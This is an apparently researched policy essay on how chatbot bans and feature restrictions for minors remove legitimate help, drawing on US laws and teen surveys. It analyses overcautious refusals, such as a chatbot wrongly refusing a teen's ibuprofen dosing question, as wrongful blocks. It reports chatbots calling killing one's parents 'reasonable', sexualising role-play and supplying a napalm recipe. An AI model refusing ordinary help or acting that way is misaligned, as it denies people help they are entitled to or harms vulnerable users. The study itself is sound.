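# Estimating the legitimate help teenagers lose when chatbot access is banned

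## What does a ban take away, and why does nobody record the loss?

Chatbots are programs that hold open-ended conversations, using a language model to generate each reply. The best known are general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which can check an equation, translate a letter or discuss a quarrel with a friend. A companion chatbot is one that a company designs, or a person uses, for a continuing personal relationship or for role-play. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes companion chatbots as tools that simulate human connection. The two kinds overlap in practice, because a teenager can confide in an assistant meant for office work and a role-play character can explain photosynthesis.

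Companies and legislators have begun to restrict minors' use of chatbots after lawsuits in which families blamed them for a child's self-harm or suicide. In the United States, most of the activity is at the state level. Ambrose (2026) reported nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026 in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from a think tank that opposes blanket bans. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described the states as acting where Congress had not.

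A rule that keeps a fifteen-year-old away from a chatbot that might flirt with her can also keep her away from one that would explain her chemistry homework. Explaining homework is legitimate help, meaning help that serves the teenager's own interests and that an informed and reasonable parent, teacher or clinician would allow. People can report the harm a chatbot does, but help that a teenager never received leaves almost no record, so the lost help is much harder to estimate than the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

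### What each kind of restriction removes

Some restrictions take away much more than others. A blanket ban, like those in the top two rows of the table, bars everyone under a certain age from a chatbot or a type of chatbot, whatever they want to use it for. The restrictions in the other two rows let minors keep access but change what they get.

| Restriction | Current example | What minors lose | What they keep |
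|---|---|---|---|
| Adults-only service | Claude, a general-purpose assistant with a minimum age of 18 | Every use of the consumer app | Other organisations' products built on the same models |
| Ban on one type of use | Character.AI, a role-play service, since 25 November 2025 | Open-ended chat with characters | Videos, stories and streams made with characters |
| Feature restriction | New York's S9051B, in force from 1 January 2027 | Twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour, among them simulated friendship and memory of personal matters | Access, and direct answers to questions |
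| Protective defaults | California's SB 1119, most duties from 1 July 2027 | Lasting memory, notifications and more than two hours a day, unless a parent changes the setting | Access within those limits |

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require Claude users to be at least 18, or older where local rules on consent demand it. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of use by a minor, and account holders can regain access by proving they are adults through Yoti, an age-checking firm. Some US states now require app stores to verify ages and pass the result to developers. Anthropic uses that result to stop minors from creating an account or signing in on the mobile app.

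The rule takes away help with algebra and code along with everything else, even though Anthropic has written that AI tools can offer younger users significant benefits, such as tutoring and test preparation. Instead, the company lets other organisations build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards and tell users that they are talking to an AI system. The safeguards it suggests include age checks, content filters and monitoring. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* allow a school to give access to its own employees but do not include pupils among the users. So a tutoring firm may sell a fifteen-year-old lessons that run on Claude, but he may not ask Claude the same question directly. His loss depends on whether anyone has built a product for what he wants, and whether he can find it and pay for it.

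When OpenAI's age prediction suggests that a user is under 18, the company keeps the account active and moves it into ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections.

Character.AI lets people talk with AI personas. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reported that the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025, after a transition that began with a cap of two hours a day. Minors could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The ban covers open-ended chat whatever its content, so it stops fantasy adventures with a persona as well as romances.

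The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would impose a similar ban by law. Companies could no longer provide minors with companions that simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions, and would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026. Medill dates the vote to 29 April, gives the count as 22 to 0, and adds that every chatbot would have to verify its users' ages. As written, the bill would still allow homework help from a general-purpose assistant, but a court that read "emotional interactions" broadly could put that help at risk. Civil liberties groups already call the bill's language overly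 broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The full Senate had not scheduled a floor vote as of 4 May, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026). At the end of October, Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

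New York's new law, which some news reports present as a ban on companion chatbots for minors, lets minors keep their access and requires operators to withhold only twelve listed features. It also applies to more than companion chatbots. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes that this includes tools nobody markets as companions, and The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* gives ChatGPT as an example.

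Under that list, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal or professional relationship, give personal opinions, flatter, or raise the user's emotions beyond what a direct answer needs. It may not use anything the user revealed about health or personal matters more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. It also may not produce sexually explicit material, promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, or encourage a child to keep secrets or avoid professional help.

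Few parents would miss those last items, but some of the others are much closer to ordinary help. Read literally, the clause on personal opinions could stop a chatbot from telling a student which of two opening paragraphs it finds stronger. The clause on human characters could rule out a practice job interview or a conversation in French with an invented shopkeeper. A girl who described her panic attacks on Monday would have to describe them again on Tuesday. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear where normal responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Chatbots could still provide explanations, worked problems, code, drafts, facts, and direct replies to questions about feelings.

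Governor Newsom of California signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) lists it as Chapter 190 of that year's statutes. The law, whose terms the National Law Review sets out, covers a narrower class than New York's: systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It excludes customer-service and technical chatbots, as well as certain educational ones. By default, operators must switch off lasting memory (with some different provisions from age 16) and push notifications for child users, and limit use to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. A parent with a linked account can change each of these settings, or shut off access altogether for a child under 16.

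These defaults limit the duration and continuity of conversations but don't rule out any subject. The limits matter little to someone who wants a date for a history essay, and rather more to someone halfway through a long story. Separately, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent certain conduct, including simulated romance, attempts to diagnose or treat a health problem, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. This duty applies regardless of the parental settings.

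Under both state laws, an operator can adapt its product for minors or turn them away, and much of the loss depends on which it chooses. New York's penalties of up to $25,000 per violation may make turning minors away look cheaper. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a lobbying memo against an earlier version of the bill, predicted that companies might withdraw educational tools that poorer students use in place of a private tutor. This forecast comes from an interested party, and the law has yet to take effect. Still, a company that closes its service to under-18s turns a feature restriction into a blanket ban.

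Stan (2026), in *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots*, reported in June that Canada's proposed Digital Safety Act would bar under-16s from social media but not from chatbots, which it would regulate.

### Two kinds of error

Any rule about what teenagers may do with a chatbot will sort some exchanges wrongly. There are four possible results.

| | The rule allows the exchange | The rule stops the exchange |
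|---|---|---|
| **The exchange would be legitimate help** | Help received | Wrongful block (a false positive) |
| **The exchange would be harmful** | Missed harm (a false negative) | Harm prevented |

The forgone benefit is the good that teenagers would have had from the exchanges in the top right cell. Counting wrongful blocks does not measure it, because blocks vary so much in importance. A student who cannot find out whether a symptom needs a doctor may lose something serious, while one who cannot get a synonym loses seconds.

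A blanket ban, so far as teenagers obey it, leaves no missed harm on the banned service and turns all legitimate help there into wrongful blocks. Softer rules allow some exchanges and block others, so they make both errors. Under a context-sensitive policy, for example, the chatbot decides by what a user asks and by signs of age or risk, rather than by age alone. Making such a policy stricter usually reduces missed harm and increases wrongful blocks. To choose a sensible level of strictness, a legislator would want a count of each error, but counts of wrongful blocks are much harder to get.

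### How the record goes missing

A harmful conversation leaves a transcript on the teenager's phone or the company's servers, and the victim's parents may sue. Two families in Texas sued Character.AI over the alleged psychological abuse of children aged 11 and 17. Nolan reported that their suit quotes a chatbot suggesting that killing one's parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time. The Indian Express recounts the cases of Sewell Setzer, who was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, and Adam Raine, who was 16 and whose family sued OpenAI in August 2025. Google and Character.AI settled several suits in January 2026, including the one from Setzer's mother. Bereaved parents were in the room when the Senate committee voted on the GUARD Act.

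The new laws will make this record fuller. California's requires operators to give third parties a way to report incidents involving a child safety risk. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep those conversations for at least three years. The state's attorney general must open a public complaints channel by 2028, and New York's attorney general must run a website for complaints about whether operators comply. The record will still not be a complete count, since lawsuits contain allegations and many teenagers who come to harm will tell no one. But it gives researchers a place to start studying the harm.

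Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks how many ibuprofen tablets she can safely take in a day for period pain, and the chatbot, under a cautious policy, treats the question as a sign of overdose risk and refuses to answer. This is probably a wrongful block, and she is unlikely to complain, but the company still has her question and the refusal in its logs. It could draw 1,000 refusals to teenage accounts at random and have nurses and teachers judge whether each request was legitimate. If 150 were, the company could estimate that 15 percent of its refusals to teenagers were mistakes and apply that rate to the total. It has the records to do this, though it may never do so or may keep the result private.

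Under a ban she sends no message. The number of wrongful blocks is a product of three things:

wrongful blocks = requests × share that are legitimate × share of legitimate requests that the rule stops

Under a context-sensitive policy, reviewers can estimate all three terms from logs, provided they sample answered requests as well as refused ones. Under a ban that teenagers obey, the last term is 1, and nobody observes the other two. A company can at best count failed sign-ins, which don't show what each person wanted, and teenagers who know the rule don't try to sign in. Teenagers who lie about their age and get through look like adults in the data, so the company cannot easily tell how many minors the ban has kept out.

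The appeals process does not help here because it only corrects mistakes about age. Anthropic and OpenAI both let adults they have wrongly taken for minors verify their age and get full access. A fifteen-year-old whose age the system got right has nothing to appeal, however harmless her question.

Feature restrictions fall in between because they leave a partial record of the loss. If a chatbot can no longer recall last week's conversation, an analyst can still read this week's log and might notice that teenagers repeat themselves or give up sooner than they used to. But the log won't show the better answer the chatbot could have given with memory.

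Officials also focus on the harm chatbots may do rather than on what a ban takes away. Governor Hochul's office supported the New York law by citing a survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion. That number is striking as a measure of exposure to harm, but it equally measures how many teenagers might lose something under a ban. Neither state law includes a provision for finding out whether they do.

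The unrecorded loss is not necessarily large. The answer to the ibuprofen question is on the packet, and a pharmacist or parent could also give it. The net loss is the forgone benefit minus the replacement, which is the help another source provides instead of the chatbot. For some uses, the net loss may be close to zero. Because the loss goes unrecorded, complaints can't show whether it is large or small.

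### The parallel with drug approval

Economists have studied this problem in the regulation of medicines. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have reached the American market without the requirement, then compared the prediction with the actual number. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half. He estimated that patients lost more from the drugs that never arrived than they saved by avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too, so some of the fall would have happened anyway.

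The asymmetry behind Peltzman's totals is hard to dispute, whatever one makes of the totals themselves. A patient injured by a bad drug has a medical chart that names the drug, but when a patient dies while a good drug is waiting for approval, the death certificate records only the disease. Regulators therefore hear a great deal about the first kind of harm and nothing about the second, which gives them a reason to be slow. The loss is similarly hidden when a student fails chemistry after losing access to a chatbot, because students fail chemistry for many reasons and no one will record this one. Peltzman estimated the hidden loss using a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people under a different rule. Anyone who wants to measure what teenagers lose under a chatbot ban has to do something similar.

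The comparison with delayed drugs fails because companies released chatbots without the kind of trials that drugs go through. Manufacturers test drugs before selling them, so when an effective drug is late, a trial has usually shown how much it helps each patient, and an analyst can multiply that benefit by the number of patients who waited. Chatbots had no measured benefit per teenager to multiply and no demonstration of safety, which weakens any claim that a ban withholds something of proven value. California will require a risk assessment before an operator releases a new companion chatbot, but that assessment concerns harms, whereas a drug trial measures harm and benefit in the same patients.

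Chatbots are easier to study in another respect. Few people have used a drug that regulators hold back, whereas teenagers had been talking to Character.AI's personas well before the company stopped them. Researchers can therefore compare the periods before and after the cut-off and ask former users what they did next. Because teenagers were already using the chatbots, cutting them off can also do a kind of harm that has no counterpart in Peltzman's case. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, objected at the time that it had not addressed what a sudden cut-off might do to young people who had become emotionally dependent.

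## What do teenagers use chatbots for?

Any estimate of the help lost to a ban has to start with how teenagers use chatbots when they are allowed to. Three large American surveys cover this. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) is about companion chatbots and is the source of the 72 percent that Governor Hochul's office cited. Robb and Mann wrote it for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that researches children's media use and lobbies for their protection. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covers chatbots of every kind and was written for the Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers AI in general and includes younger children. Common Sense Media calls it a census, but it is a sample survey like the others.

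| | Companion survey | Pew survey | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 April to 14 May 2025 | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 18 to 26 March 2026 |
| Ages | 13 to 17 | 13 to 17 | 9 to 17 |
| Sample | 1,060 | 1,458 | 1,204 |
| Margin of error | ±4.2 points | ±3.3 points | ±3.8 points |
| Subject | AI companions | AI chatbots | Any kind of AI |
| Question about uses | "Which of the following describes how you use or view AI companions?" | "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" | "How often do you use AI for...?" |

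### Who answered, and about what

The firms that ran these surveys relied mainly on standing panels they recruit from random samples of American households. The exception was the companion survey, which drew 719 teenagers from such a panel and 341 from a commercial panel that people join by answering adverts and invitations. All three firms weighted the answers so the samples matched the population on traits such as age, sex, race and region.

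Weighting can't correct the results if people who refuse to take part use chatbots differently from those who agree, and most people refuse. The response rate, counting everyone who declined or dropped out, was 1.2 percent for Pew, 4 percent for the census and about 10 percent for the random part of the companion survey. In the Pew survey, 449 of 2,067 eligible households dropped out because the parent would not let Pew contact the teenager. Nobody knows whether those teenagers use chatbots more or less than the rest.

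Common Sense Media has a stake in the results of its companion survey because it supports a law banning companions for minors, as it says in its announcement of the survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). But NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, collected the data, and Robb and Mann published figures that do not help the case for a ban, such as the 67 percent of teenagers who find companions less satisfying to talk to than friends.

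The surveys differ more in their definitions than in their samples. Pew asked about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", which is roughly what a blanket ban would cover. The census told children that AI included chatbots, the summaries at the top of search results, image generators, learning tools such as Khanmigo and writing assistants such as Grammarly. By that definition, 86 percent of children aged 9 to 17 use AI. Search summaries are the most common kind (75 percent have used them), and 67 percent have used a chatbot. One chart in the census report labels that 67 percent as a share of AI users, but 823 of the 1,204 children had used a chatbot, so it must be a share of all the children surveyed.

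The census is an imperfect guide to the help teenagers would lose under a chatbot ban, because it also counts AI use that a ban would leave in place. A child who reads Google's AI summary of the French Revolution, for example, counts as an AI user but would still have that summary.

### The catalogue

The next table groups the answers from all three surveys by type of use. The "share of all" is the percentage of all young people surveyed, including those who have never used a chatbot. The "share of users" is the percentage of chatbot users in the Pew survey, of users of any AI in the census, and of teenagers who have tried a companion in the companion survey. Figures marked with a tilde are calculated. For the census, they are the share of users multiplied by 0.86, the proportion of children who use AI. For the companion survey, they are the share of all divided by 0.72, the proportion who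 have tried a companion.

| Use | Survey and wording | Share of all | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | Pew: help with schoolwork | 54% | 85% |
| Homework | Census: help with schoolwork or homework | ~73% | 85% |
| Creative | Pew: create or edit images or videos | 38% | 59% |
| Creative | Census: create images, videos, stories, music or apps | ~65% | 75% |
| Creative | Companion survey: role-play or imaginative scenarios | 12% | ~17% |
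| Information | Pew: search for information | 57% | 89% |
| Information | Pew: summarise an article, book or video | 42% | 65% |
| Information | Pew: get news | 19% | 30% |
| Information | Census: information or advice about health or body | ~49% | 57% |
| Information | Census: advice on decisions about the future | ~42% | 49% |
| Emotional support | Companion survey: emotional or mental health support | 12% | ~17% |
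| Emotional support | Pew: emotional support or advice | 12% | 18% |
| Emotional support | Census: discuss feelings or personal problems | ~32% | 37% |
| Social practice | Companion survey: conversation or social practice | 18% | ~25% |
| Social practice | Census: practise conversations or social skills | ~34% | 40% |
| Company | Pew: casual conversation | 16% | 25% |
| Entertainment | Pew: fun or entertainment | 47% | 74% |
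| Entertainment | Census: entertainment or just for fun | ~77% | 89% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would double-count some uses. A teenager who asks for help with an essay on eating disorders may be doing homework, looking for health information and talking about herself in the same conversation.

Homework is near the top of the list in every survey that asked about it. Pew found that 48 percent of all teenagers had used a chatbot to research a topic for school, 43 percent to solve a maths problem and 35 percent to edit something they had written. Most don't rely on chatbots heavily for schoolwork. Ten percent said they did all or most of it with a chatbot's help, 21 percent some and 23 percent a little, while 45 percent did not use chatbots for it at all. "Help with schoolwork" can mean asking why an inequality flips when you multiply by a negative number, or pasting in the whole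 worksheet. Of the teenagers surveyed by McClain and colleagues, 59 percent thought that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often.

Creative use hardly changes with age. About three quarters of AI users in each of the census's age groups had made something with AI, and one child wrote of using it for "making creatures (my personal fave)". But this figure includes anything made with any AI tool, and 41 percent of children had used an image or video generator such as Midjourney or Canva's, so much of this use would continue under a ban on chatbots. A ban would affect stories and role-play more, because the conversation with the chatbot is itself the activity.

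The share of AI users who ask health questions rises with age, from 42 percent of those aged 9 to 12 to 75 percent of those aged 16 and 17. Seeking advice about the future also becomes more common with age, reaching 64 percent among the oldest group, who are choosing colleges and jobs. The Pew survey did not list either use, so it leaves out two of the more serious things teenagers ask about.

Fewer children use AI for personal matters than for homework, and those who do mostly use it less often. Common Sense Media's daily and weekly answers, added together, show that 50 percent of AI users turned to AI for fun at least once a week and 48 percent for schoolwork. About 35 percent used it that often for making things, 18 percent for health, 15 percent each for practising conversations and for advice about the future, and 13 percent for talking about feelings.

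### What companion users are looking for

The announcement from Common Sense Media led with the 72 percent of teenagers who had used a companion at least once. Robb and Mann counted 52 percent as regular users, who used one at least a few times a month, including 13 percent who did so every day and 21 percent who did so a few times a week. That leaves 20 percent of teenagers who had tried a companion but seldom went back, and who would lose little from a ban.

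Thirty-three percent of all teenagers used companions for what Robb and Mann classify as social interaction and relationships. The most common of these uses was conversation or social practice (18 percent), followed by emotional or mental health support (12 percent) and role-playing or imaginative scenarios (12 percent). Nine percent used or saw a companion as a friend or best friend, and 8 percent used one for romantic or flirtatious interactions. These shares add up to 59 percent, so teenagers who used companions socially reported nearly two of these uses on average. A rule aimed at romantic use would therefore often affect teenagers who also use the same character to rehearse a difficult conversation.

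The question was how teenagers "use or view" companions, so the answers mix behaviour with opinion. A girl who ticked "friend" may have been describing how the companion feels to her rather than how she uses it. The most common answer was "as a tool or program", at 46 percent.

Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot*, an article for Education Week, reported that about a third of companion users used them for social purposes. That third is actually a share of all 1,060 teenagers, and would be about 46 percent of companion users.

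Robb and Mann also asked the 758 companion users to choose up to three reasons for using companions. Thirty percent said it was entertaining and 28 percent were curious about the technology. Eighteen percent used companions for advice, 17 percent because they were always available to talk to, 14 percent because they didn't judge, and 12 percent because they could tell them things they wouldn't tell friends or family. Between 6 and 9 percent chose each of three other reasons: feeling less lonely, practising social skills, and finding it easier than talking to real people.

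Those reasons affect how easily something else could replace a companion. Teenagers can find entertainment elsewhere, and curiosity tends to wear off. It is harder to find a friend or teacher who is awake at two in the morning, won't judge and won't tell anyone. So the teenagers with the most to lose may well be among the 12 to 17 percent who gave these less popular reasons, though the survey did not ask what they would do without a companion.

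### Why the figures disagree

Pew found that 12 percent of teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Six months later, 37 percent of AI users in the census had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, which is about 32 percent of all the children surveyed (0.37 × 0.86). An estimate of what teenagers lose could be nearly three times as large if it starts from 32 percent rather than 12 percent.

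Some of the gap arises because the census defines users more broadly than Pew does. In Pew's survey, 64 percent of teenagers used chatbots and 18 percent of those users confided in them, which gives 12 percent of all teenagers. If Pew had used the census's definition and the extra users had confided at the same rate, its figure would have been about 15 percent (0.18 × 0.86). That is probably too high, because people don't confide in a search summary. The broader definition explains most of the gap for homework, because 85 percent of users in both surveys had used AI for school and the census had more users.

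Adjusting for age widens the gap between the census and Pew's survey. The census includes children as young as nine, who are less likely than teenagers to confide in AI. Among AI users, 29 percent of those aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or problems with it, compared with 39 percent of those aged 13 to 15 and 48 percent of those aged 16 and 17. Leaving out the younger children, and assuming equal numbers at each remaining age, raises the census figure to about 38 percent of all teenagers, compared with Pew's 12 percent.

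For a change in teenagers' habits between October and March to explain the difference between the surveys, confiding in chatbots would have had to triple. Chatbot use probably did grow, but only by about a seventh. By the same arithmetic, about 73 percent of teenagers in the census had used a chatbot, compared with Pew's 64 percent, although Pew asked whether they "ever use" one and the census question was whether they had "ever used" one.

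Most of the difference must then come from the wording. A boy who complains to ChatGPT about his brother has discussed a personal problem, but he might not say he got emotional support. The answer options may matter too. Pew's question was yes or no, so a teenager who had done this once had to decide whether it counted. The census offered a scale from never to almost constantly, and 14 of the 37 percentage points came from children who said they did it less than once a month. Only 13 percent of AI users, or about 11 percent of all the children, did it every week. That is close to Pew's figure, although Pew didn't ask about frequency.

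Answers about social practice depend just as much on how the question is worded. In the companion survey, 18 percent of all teenagers, equivalent to a quarter of companion users, chose conversation or social practice as a use. But when companion users were later asked which practised skills they had applied in real life, 39 percent named at least one.

Both figures for emotional support are valid. Pew's 12 percent is a reasonable count of teenagers who would say they had gone to a chatbot for support or advice, while the census's 38 percent is closer to a count of those who have ever brought up anything personal. The loss should be estimated separately with each. How often teenagers use chatbots this way also matters, but it doesn't determine how much they would lose, since one good answer about a frightening symptom could be worth more than a year of weekly chats about school.

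### Did teenagers mistake assistants for companions?

The 72 percent figure for companions is harder to reconcile with the other surveys. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so the figure should be lower than the share of teenagers who use any chatbot, which Pew put at only 64 percent a few months later. Chance is unlikely to explain the 8-point gap, because the margin of error on the difference between the two surveys is about 5 points. Even in the census, ten months after the companion survey, only about 73 percent of teenagers had used any chatbot. If the 72 and 73 percent figures are both right, nearly every teenager who used chatbots in 2026 was already using one as a companion in the spring of 2025. But Pew found that only 16 percent had used one for casual conversation.

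Michael Robb, who co-wrote the companion report, suspected the same problem. He told Klein the percentage was so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. The report lists this confusion among its limitations. Robb added that many young people were probably still using companions even if the numbers were somewhat inflated.

The survey tried to distinguish companions from other chatbots. Before answering, teenagers read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters" for personal conversation, followed by a notice that the survey was not about homework helpers or voice assistants. But the definition also said that ChatGPT and Claude could count when people used them as companions. A fifteen-year-old who mostly does algebra with ChatGPT and once told it about a bad day could honestly say that they had used a companion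 or that they hadn't. Forty-six percent called companions a tool or program, which also suggests that many had an assistant in mind.

This mistake affects the 33 percent figure for social uses less, because anyone who ticks role-play, friendship or emotional support is describing a social use, whichever product they have in mind. That makes 33 percent a better starting point than 72 percent for counting who might lose something under a law aimed at companions, such as the GUARD Act. It may still be too high, because some of those teenagers get their emotional support from a general-purpose assistant that the law might not cover.

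### A check from Britain

American and British children use chatbots at similar rates. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) summarises a survey of 1,000 young people by Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, which found that 64 percent of children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot. The American census put the figure at 67 percent for the same ages. British children also used chatbots mostly for schoolwork and information, and a smaller group used them for conversation and advice. ChatGPT was the most popular product in both countries.

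Wording matters a great deal in survey questions about friendship. According to Neugnot-Cerioli, 35 percent of the children in the British survey said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. In the American companion survey, only 9 percent said that they used or viewed a companion as a friend. A conversation can feel friendly without the child thinking of the chatbot as a friend, so the two results may reflect much the same experience.

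### What the conversations contain

Surveys can count how many teenagers have used a chatbot for a given purpose, but they can't show what the chatbot said, whether it was correct, or whether the teenager was better off for it. A girl who got a sensible answer about her period and a girl who got a wrong one both count once under "health or body". Most users told Pew that chatbots had been helpful for completing schoolwork, but a pupil can finish an assignment without learning anything from it. Estimating the net loss also requires knowing what the same teenagers would have done without a chatbot, which none of the three surveys shows.

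Real conversations would fill part of the gap, and researchers have begun to collect them. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 Character.AI conversations donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21. Some took 40 minutes to read. The researchers showed eight short extracts to parents and experts and asked what benefits and concerns they saw. *YouthSafe* (2025) collected 344 conversations, averaging about 12 turns each, by helping teenagers export their chat histories from ChatGPT, Character.AI, Snapchat's chatbot and others.

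Both collections are too small, and too dependent on volunteers, to show how common any use is. Teenagers may also hold back the conversations that matter most to them. The *YouthSafe* team wanted to train software to detect risky exchanges, so it split the conversations into pieces and labelled them by type of risk rather than by the help they contained. Teachers and nurses could label the help in the same conversations, which would give a first idea of how much of the volunteers' use is legitimate.

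The companies hold far larger records, but they publish little about minors. A large 2025 study of ChatGPT messages excluded users who had given an age under 18, people who had not logged in, and deleted conversations. It may still have included teenagers who had claimed to be adults. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports up to 70 million study conversations a week on ChatGPT, but this figure combines all age groups and comes from the company that sells the product. OpenAI could publish the same count for ChatGPT for Teens alone.

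## Which of these uses count as legitimate help?

Not every use of a chatbot benefits the teenager. To estimate what a ban takes away, an analyst has to sort the uses, preferably using tests that two people could apply to the same conversation and mostly agree on.

### Three tests

Legitimate help, as defined earlier, has to pass tests of permission and interests. A test of habit also makes sense, because help that is good once can be bad if a teenager uses it every night.

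Help passes the permission test if an informed and reasonable adult would allow it. The right adult depends on the subject: a teacher for an essay, a clinician for a symptom. The test can't defer to current rules, because a ban would then make every use illegitimate, and teenagers would by definition lose no legitimate help. School rules raise the same problem. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 23 percent said their school bans AI, but few teachers at those schools would mind a pupil asking a chatbot at home what a covalent bond is.

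The interests test asks whether the teenager is better off for the help. A finished worksheet is something she wants, but so is passing the exam in June. Fun counts too, and a silly story about a dragon doesn't have to improve anyone. (How far a valuation should defer to her own preferences is a separate problem.)

Help passes the habit test if it would still serve a teenager who turned to it every time the need arose. Failing this test is less serious than failing the others. It doesn't disqualify a single exchange, but it means an analyst shouldn't estimate a year's benefit by multiplying the value of one good evening by 365.

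| What the teenager asks for | Would a reasonable adult allow it? | Does it serve her interests? | Would it as a habit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why you add 9 to complete the square in x² + 6x | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she tries the next one alone |
| The solution, to copy out | Rarely | It saves time, but she may learn less | No |
| Which paragraphs of her essay repeat each other | Usually | Yes | Yes, if she learns to spot repetition |
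| The essay itself | Not if it is for a mark | Only the mark | No |
| Practice at telling a friend that a joke hurt | Usually | Yes | Yes, if she then talks to the friend |
| A character to talk to instead of friends | Rarely | It may comfort her tonight | No |
| Whether it is normal for one breast to grow first | A clinician would; some parents might not | Yes | Yes |
| How to hide an eating disorder | No | No | No |

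The same reply can belong in different rows. For example, "x = 7" is a shortcut for a boy who hasn't started the problem but a useful check for one who has just solved it. Both uses are common. Of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey who used AI for schoolwork, 43 percent used it to check finished answers and 25 percent used its answers unchanged.

Whether a chatbot's help with an essay is legitimate depends largely on what the teacher is marking. A history teacher who cares about the argument may not mind a chatbot fixing the commas, but an English teacher who set a punctuation exercise would. Disability also matters. Forty-four percent of teenagers with a formal support plan at school had adjusted an AI tool to their learning needs, for example to transcribe or read aloud, compared with 34 percent of those without a plan.

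Most companion users don't seem to be replacing their friends. Robb and Mann found that 80 percent spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6 percent spent less. But a third had at some point taken something important or serious to a companion instead of a person. Amber Childs, an associate professor of psychiatry at Yale, said in CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* that parents need to know whether a teenager is using chatbots in the absence of other connection or support. That is a sensible version of the habit test, but a girl with nobody else to talk to is the most likely to fail it, and she may also lose the most if the chatbot is taken away. It seems better to count what the conversations do for her as a benefit and her reliance on them as a harm, and to measure both before weighing one against the other.

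A parent's refusal alone can't determine whether a use is legitimate, as questions about puberty and sex show. Joshua Goodman, a psychologist at Southern Oregon University, told CBS News that teenagers who can't discuss their sexuality with adults may find it easier to ask AI about sexual health, and that this isn't necessarily bad. Requests for dangerous instructions are easier to judge. No pattern of use makes it acceptable for a chatbot to supply a recipe for napalm, as one did when Common Sense Media tested companion chatbots.

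### When a conversation changes sides

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for comments on her introduction. It tells her the opening sentence is vague, so she asks for an example of a better one, and then for a better paragraph. She keeps making requests like these, and after forty minutes the chatbot has written her essay. Most teachers would approve of the first request and object to the last, but they might disagree about where the help stopped being legitimate.

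Role-play can drift in a similar way. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) examines posts on Reddit. One parent who had read a child's chat history described a conversation that began harmlessly and became explicit. A teenager complained that the bots soon turned every sweet romance sexual. Conversations can also become more valuable as they go on. One teenager began by discussing what had seemed to be bullying and came to recognise it as sexual assault.

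It therefore makes sense to judge each request and its reply separately, in light of what came before. A rater judging whole conversations would have to either reject the useful comments on the introduction or approve the ghostwritten essay. A blanket ban removes both. A context-sensitive policy could in principle allow the comments and refuse the essay, though it would have to set the point at which help stops.

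### Where students draw the line

Pew found that 59 percent of teenagers think students at their school cheat with chatbots at least somewhat often. That total combines the 34 percent who said extremely or very often with the 25 percent who said somewhat often. Another 14 percent said rarely or never, and 15 percent weren't sure. McClain and colleagues found that the share was 76 percent among teenagers who use chatbots for schoolwork.

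Pew Research Center (2026) asked about other students and did not define "cheat", so the 59 percent figure does not measure how much homework help is cheating. If two students in a class paste every worksheet into a chatbot and everyone knows it, the whole class could truthfully answer "very often".

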